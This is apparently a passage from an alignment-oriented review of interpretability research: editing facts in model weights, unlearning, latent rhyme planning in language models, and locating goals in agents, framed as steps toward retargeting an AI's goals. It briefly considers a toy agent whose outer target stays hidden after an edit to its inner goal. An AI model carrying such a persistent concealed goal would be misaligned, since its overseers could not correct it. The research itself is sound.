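ROME worked best in roughly the layers that Meng and colleagues had identified by causal tracing, and they took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. Their comparison averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether causal tracing also predicts the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

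They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and used ROME to edit each fact in nine different layers. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved,

(p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before).

For example, an edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If facts are easiest to edit where they are stored, an edit should score higher in layers where tracing found a strong effect. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

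ROME's scores left little variation for tracing to explain, averaging 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. However, tracing also predicted little when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods whose scores varied more, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across all these experiments, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in scores.

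They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh what several others have contributed. Someone who wants to override a fact may therefore not need to find where it is stored first, and a successful edit doesn't prove that they found it.

### Overriding and erasing

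A network may still contain a fact after an edit overrides it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that edits should target the stage where the model looks up the fact, because someone may find another way to extract a fact that is still in the activations.

Testing this properly requires knowing where the information is, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) put it in known weights themselves. They further trained two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on the personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They divided these people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove the details of half the groups, using three existing methods, and checked which weights each method had changed.

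Their measure is the probability that the change to a randomly chosen storage weight looked more like a removal than the change to a randomly chosen other weight. Guessing scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored 0.515, even though it had almost completely stopped the model from giving out the addresses. A fourth method could edit only the storage weights, so it inevitably scored high, at 0.915. When Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained the edited models on other people's details, some of the deleted addresses came back in every case, but fewest in the models edited by the fourth method. For phone and licence numbers, the best ordinary method resisted this attack just as well.

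The findings of Hase and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues do not really conflict, because the choice of which weights to edit mattered little for changing a model's output but more for making the change last. However, Boglioni and colleagues had confined the information to known weights, and they acknowledge that ordinary training may not do this.

### Side effects of editing weights

Multiple-choice exams can miss an edit's side effects, because a model can keep getting the same questions right while its other answers change. According to *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), edits to Llama 3 8B barely affected its score on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. ROME, the worst method on this test, lowered the score by only 1.17%. The paper argues that such exams are insufficient and that researchers should compare the model's answers before and after the edit.

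Editing weights sometimes does obvious damage. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) used ROME to replace a model's answers with incorrect ones, and the model began to write gibberish. Meng and colleagues had designed ROME to change one fact at a time, not as a practical tool for large numbers of edits.

The damage also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only how much the models' representations overlapped, keeping the data and removal methods the same. With all three methods, removing the targeted knowledge did less damage to everything else in the models with less overlap, as the ROME formula would predict. This suggests that training a network to keep its features apart could make it easier to edit.

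### From facts to goals

Researchers have mostly edited facts because facts are convenient. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that a fact has a clear subject, relation and answer, and that it is still unknown whether other kinds of learning are stored in similar places. The arithmetic of overlapping keys applies to any edit of ROME's form, whatever its purpose. So does the warning that an edit can succeed without targeting the place where the information was stored.

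Measuring side effects does not carry over as easily from facts to goals. ROME's edit takes effect mainly when the model reads "Space Needle", which is rare, so researchers can check whether everything else stays the same. A new overall goal should change what an agent does in most situations, so researchers would have to work out which changes follow from the new goal and which show lost knowledge or skill.

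Using ROME also requires knowing the right output in advance. ROME can optimize a value to produce the word "Paris", but nobody can list the right actions for an agent that is supposed to use its internal search to find its own way of doing what the user intends.

The difference between overriding and erasing probably matters more for goals than for facts. A model that starts saying "Seattle" again after further training has made one mistake, but an old goal that comes back may affect everything an agent does. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines how further training can also make researchers' knowledge of a model out of date. Its results suggest that gradient-based methods, which measure how small changes to each weight would affect the output, are better at identifying in advance some of the components that will matter after training. Wentworth expected to repeat the edit throughout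 training, and he might also have to search again for where to make it.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that when training involves sensitive data, it may be better to confine that data to chosen weights from the start than to look for it afterwards. Designers could try the same with a goal, which would give a network something like the route-finder's memory cell. Confining a goal would be harder than confining an email address, because a goal affects what an agent practises and therefore what it learns in all its other weights.

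## Planned words as targets inside language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. This procedure doesn't require a plan, but planning helps with rhyming verse, because a poet who starts a line without knowing how it will end may find that no rhyme fits. If a language model chooses the last word before it writes the rest of the line, that word is a small target that lasts for perhaps ten words. Researchers can then change the planned word and see whether the model writes a sensible line leading to the new one, which is a very small case of retargeting.

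### Rabbit, habit and green

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic looked for planned words in the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a sparse decomposition of the activations, similar in purpose to a sparse autoencoder, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

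When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line changes well before its last word, because "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". The researchers could also add a word that the model had not been considering. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding a feature for "green" at the line break produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They tested "green" and "rabbit" this way on 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, such edits worked only at the line break.

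The model's two responses suggest that the planned word serves a separate requirement, which is to rhyme. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model chose another word that rhymes with "grab it", so that requirement still applied. But the model also wrote towards "green", which does not rhyme with "light". In Wentworth's terms, the planned word is like the target of an inner call. The "green" edit replaced that target without changing whatever required a rhyme, and nothing in the model corrected the mismatch.

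Having two candidates active at once is one part of a search, but the experiments do not show that the model evaluates them by comparing the lines it could write to reach each. The researchers also found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their decomposition missed some features. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a proprietary model, so nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

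### Two conditions for planning a word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a definition of latent planning, meaning planning that a model does not write out. Suppose that a model has read *n* tokens and has an internal representation of some token or concept *t*. It is planning if that representation meets two conditions:

1. It causes the model to write *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1 (forward planning).
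2. It causes the model to write a context in which *t* fits (backward planning).

The first condition excludes words that researchers can merely predict from the activations. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict several of the next numbers, but counting requires no plan. The second condition excludes words that the model knows early but does not prepare for. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the answer.

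Neither condition requires a search, so the definition identifies something that works like a target without settling whether a search process uses it.

### The accountant test

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. All the models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the largest did as well with "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

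The smaller models sometimes found the planned word but failed to choose a verb that agreed with it. In another test, a prompt said that there were five dogs and that four of them left. Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out that one remained, but produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

To see how the largest model succeeded, Hanna and Ameisen decomposed its activations into sparse features. They found some that represent "accountant", which activate others that promote "an". They then set the planning features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. When the right article was "an", zeroing the features made the model less likely to write it, and multiplying them made the model much more likely to. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because "a" is the usual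 choice and a model needs a plan only to depart from it. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these results could arise because the direction for "accountant" overlaps with the direction that makes the model write "an". They changed the planning features while holding all the other features fixed. Zeroing the planning features then did less harm, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. So the planning features work largely through other features, as expected if the model is preparing for a word.

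The intervention also improved results in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which usually got "an" wrong. These models had a rudimentary form of the mechanism, but often too few planning features were active.

Zeroing or multiplying a planning feature changes how strongly an existing target affects the text. Giving the model a new target is harder. When Hanna and Ameisen steered models with the planning features, the models often wrote the planned word but seldom wrote "a" or "an" before it. Writing the article evidently depends on something else in the context that calls for one, so adding a target does not ensure that the model prepares for it.

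### Couplets that start without a destination

An article comes just before its noun, but a rhyming couplet requires planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets to complete, on 43 topics. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

The model mostly rhymed without planning the line. Features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line, but the model made little use of them when it began the second. Near the end of the second line, features that detected the approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the sound from the first.

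To test whether language models plan rhymes in advance, researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line by multiplying them by −3, and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to 40% of the time. This is reasonably good, given that the models rhymed only about 60% of the time without any edit, and it is evidence of forward planning.

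The edit also changed the words before the rhyme. To test whether the new words led up to the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen took the original second line and the one written after the edit, removed the last word of each, and had the model supply it while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the words of the edited line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have reached that rhyme more easily from the edited line than from the original. Which line it completed made almost no difference, so there was little sign of backward planning.

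Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", became active just before a phrase like "in the night". When they added such features to 100 simple stories, the larger models sometimes adapted a whole phrase to fit the word. This happened in only a minority of outputs and depended heavily on the strength of the edit.

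Maar and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhymes, then added 1.5 times that difference to the activations at one token near the end of the first line. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

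Maar and colleagues also took second lines that the models had written without steering, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to finish what was left. Every model supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that planning of this kind is universal and present even in models with 1 billion weights.

The two studies disagree partly because their tests differ. A first line about the night makes a second line about darkness more likely, and a line about darkness may well end in "light" even if the model never planned it. The steering results are harder to explain this way, although an average difference between sets of lines can include some of their subject matter as well as their rhyme. Both studies found that changing the rhyme early changes the words leading up to it. For retargeting, it matters more whether those words help the model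 reach the new rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen's comparison tests this more strictly.

### Information that only one model used at the line break

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where in the text a model stores the rhyming word it will use. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest of which has 70 billion weights. At least in the largest model of each family, linear probes predicted the rhyming word much better from activations at the line break than from activations at the words that followed. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 with 1 billion weights to 0.38 with 27 billion. This did not extend to ordinary text, where probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

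They then used activation patching to find out whether the models relied on this information. One pair of prompts differed only in whether a woman felt a sudden sense of "fright" or of "fear". Ma and Rui copied activations from the "fear" version into the "fright" version, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and counted how often the second line now rhymed with "fear". They used five such pairs and 20 samples for each. When they copied the activations of every layer at once, the results for some of the larger models were:

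| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In every model except Gemma-3-27B, editing the representation of the rhyme at the line break had almost no effect, even where a probe could easily read the rhyme there. These models kept attending to the last word of the first line, consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's findings in Qwen-3. Researchers who relied on probes would have chosen the wrong place to edit in the other two large models.

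In Gemma-3-27B, the position where copying activations changes the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break around layer 30. The best single layer for copying at the line break was layer 33, where the new rhyme appeared 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

### Five heads that work together

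Some component has to carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui first changed the output of one attention head at a time in layers 27 to 45, and no single change had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word, and changed the highest-ranked ones together. Changing up to three had almost no effect, but changing five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

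A more precise edit did better. Ma and Rui ran the original prompt with only the activations at its last word replaced, and recorded what each of the five heads sent to the line break. They then inserted those five outputs into an otherwise unedited run, which excluded any influence that reached the heads from elsewhere. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break in the best layer. It never appeared when they used randomly chosen sets of heads instead.

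The rhyme's route is therefore spread across several heads that can be identified. Changing any one head fails, but changing five identified heads works nearly as well as a much larger edit. The jump in effectiveness between three heads and five resembles the behavior of the route-finder that follows the majority of its twelve cells, although Ma and Rui did not establish why it happens. Adding more heads made the edit less effective, and the rate fell to 32% at fifteen.

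A search that tested components one at a time would have missed all five. Ma and Rui found them because they knew which word determined the rhyme and could look for heads that attended to it. That method would not find a goal a model learned in training, because no word in the prompt supplies it.

Their experiments also measured only whether the rhyme changed, not whether the words before it led up to the new one, so they address Hanna and Ameisen's first condition but not the second. Ma and Rui add that the information at the line break might affect the output only when researchers insert it, so they would like further tests of whether the model uses it in normal operation.

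### Goals in a grid world

A position on a map is closer to what people usually mean by a goal than a rhyme is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested whether such a goal could be found in the activations of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids of up to 15×15 squares. A probe with a hidden layer, applied to activations from just before the model started reasoning, correctly classified about 70% of the squares as wall, open floor, agent or goal. Its predicted goal position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids. A linear probe was much less accurate, at 39% on 11×11 grids, so adding a single direction to the activations may not be enough to move the goal.

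The decoded maps also explained many of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the probe's decoded map. In those cases the model may have been heading for the goal with a poor map, in which case changing its goal would not have helped.

The study copied activations between runs on 7×7 grids with the goal or the agent in different places. Copying in any one of the three layers tested never changed the model's action in 456 runs, but copying in all layers at once always did. In 144 control runs where the right action was the same in both grids, copying never changed the action, so the edits were not simply damaging the model.

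The study plausibly concludes that the information is distributed across layers, but success from replacing all layers at once is weaker evidence of where the goal is than it may seem. Replacing everything the model has computed from the picture of the grid is nearly the same as giving it a different picture, and replacing everything just before it answers may only copy the other run's decision. There may be a small set of components between these extremes, like the five heads in Gemma-3-27B, but nobody has found one in this model.

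Other things besides the assigned goal also influence what the model does. In some grids the researchers left a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how to use keys and doors. Either way, an edit that moved the goal would leave the attraction to keys in place, much as the maze-solving mouse was still drawn to the corner after the cheese was moved.

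### Searching in written text

Reasoning models write out long deliberations before they answer, and some of these look like searches. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,696 deliberations from 14 models playing a version of four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board. Another language model turned each deliberation into a tree of the moves considered, the opponent's possible replies, and so on.

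The trees were shallow, with the longest sequence in each averaging 1.78 moves, counting both players. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, but the comparison is rough because researchers had to infer that depth from the moves people chose. Models that considered more first moves won more often, while looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the number of first moves was taken into account.

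Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models acted on the deeper parts of their trees. They scored each position *s* with a formula *h*(*s*) that counts things like three pieces in a row. For a position where the opponent moves next, they combined this score with the value of the opponent's best reply:

V(*s*) = (1 − γ)*h*(*s*) + γ min V(*s*′).

Here *s*′ ranges over the positions that the replies lead to, and γ sets how much the later moves count. Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 5 but falls to −4 after the best reply, and move B leads to one that scores 3 but falls to 2. A player chooses A if γ is below ¼ and B if it is above. At γ = 0, the player ignores the reply. For each of the 13 models with enough usable data, the γ that best predicted its choices was close to zero.

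An experiment on three of the models supported this. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the written reasoning, gave the rest back to the model and let it choose again. Deleting all discussion of the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences lowered that to 2.5% to 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

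So the written search affects the move, but mostly through a quick judgement of each candidate. This resembles the system Shah described, in which most of the competence comes from proposing and judging a few options. The study covers one unfamiliar game and 14 models, mostly from 2025. Newer models may search more deeply or make better use of what they find.

The target of this search is easy to change because the rules are in the prompt. Someone could rewrite them so that a player who gets four in a row loses. The models might not play well under the new rule, since their quick judgements might still favour making threats. Chen and colleagues did not try this, but it would be an easy way to test whether those judgements change with the target.

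A model's written text may also leave out part of its search. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons in its activations rather than in words. On multiple-choice questions, it spread its probability over several options, settled on one and, in 32% of cases, switched to another. A user could still change the question by changing the prompt, but could not tell from the output how the model searched for an answer.

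### What the planned word is for

Claude 3.5 Haiku planned "rabbit" because it needed a rhyme for a couplet someone had requested. None of the edits to the planned word affected the model's tendency to do what people ask. That tendency might come from concern for users, a habit of continuing text in a likely way, or an overall target that being helpful happens to serve for now. Any of these could lead a model to choose the same word at the same line break.

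The same is true of an assigned task. If researchers redirected Hubinger and colleagues' toy agent while it was heading for corner A in training, they would retarget only an inner call, and the agent's outermost target would still be corner B.

There may also be no outermost search. Hanna and Ameisen found no single mechanism that handled all their tasks. The models that planned for "accountant" used different features and connections for couplets, and Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning task by task, starting with the tasks that are common and matter most to their training score. This is evidence against a general-purpose search in models of this size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training does little to encourage planning, because the model always receives the correct earlier words, even when it would have chosen worse ones. In reinforcement learning,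 a model continues from its own choices, which may encourage planning, so the result may not hold for larger models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

For goals that do not produce a single telltale word, Hanna and Ameisen propose tracing causes back from a broader action, such as refusing a request. Researchers would find a direction in the activations that corresponds to refusal, then look for the features that contribute to it. Comparing these contributions across two requests could show why a model refused one and accepted the other. The comparison would be less useful for finding a target that contributes equally to both decisions, since its contributions would cancel out.
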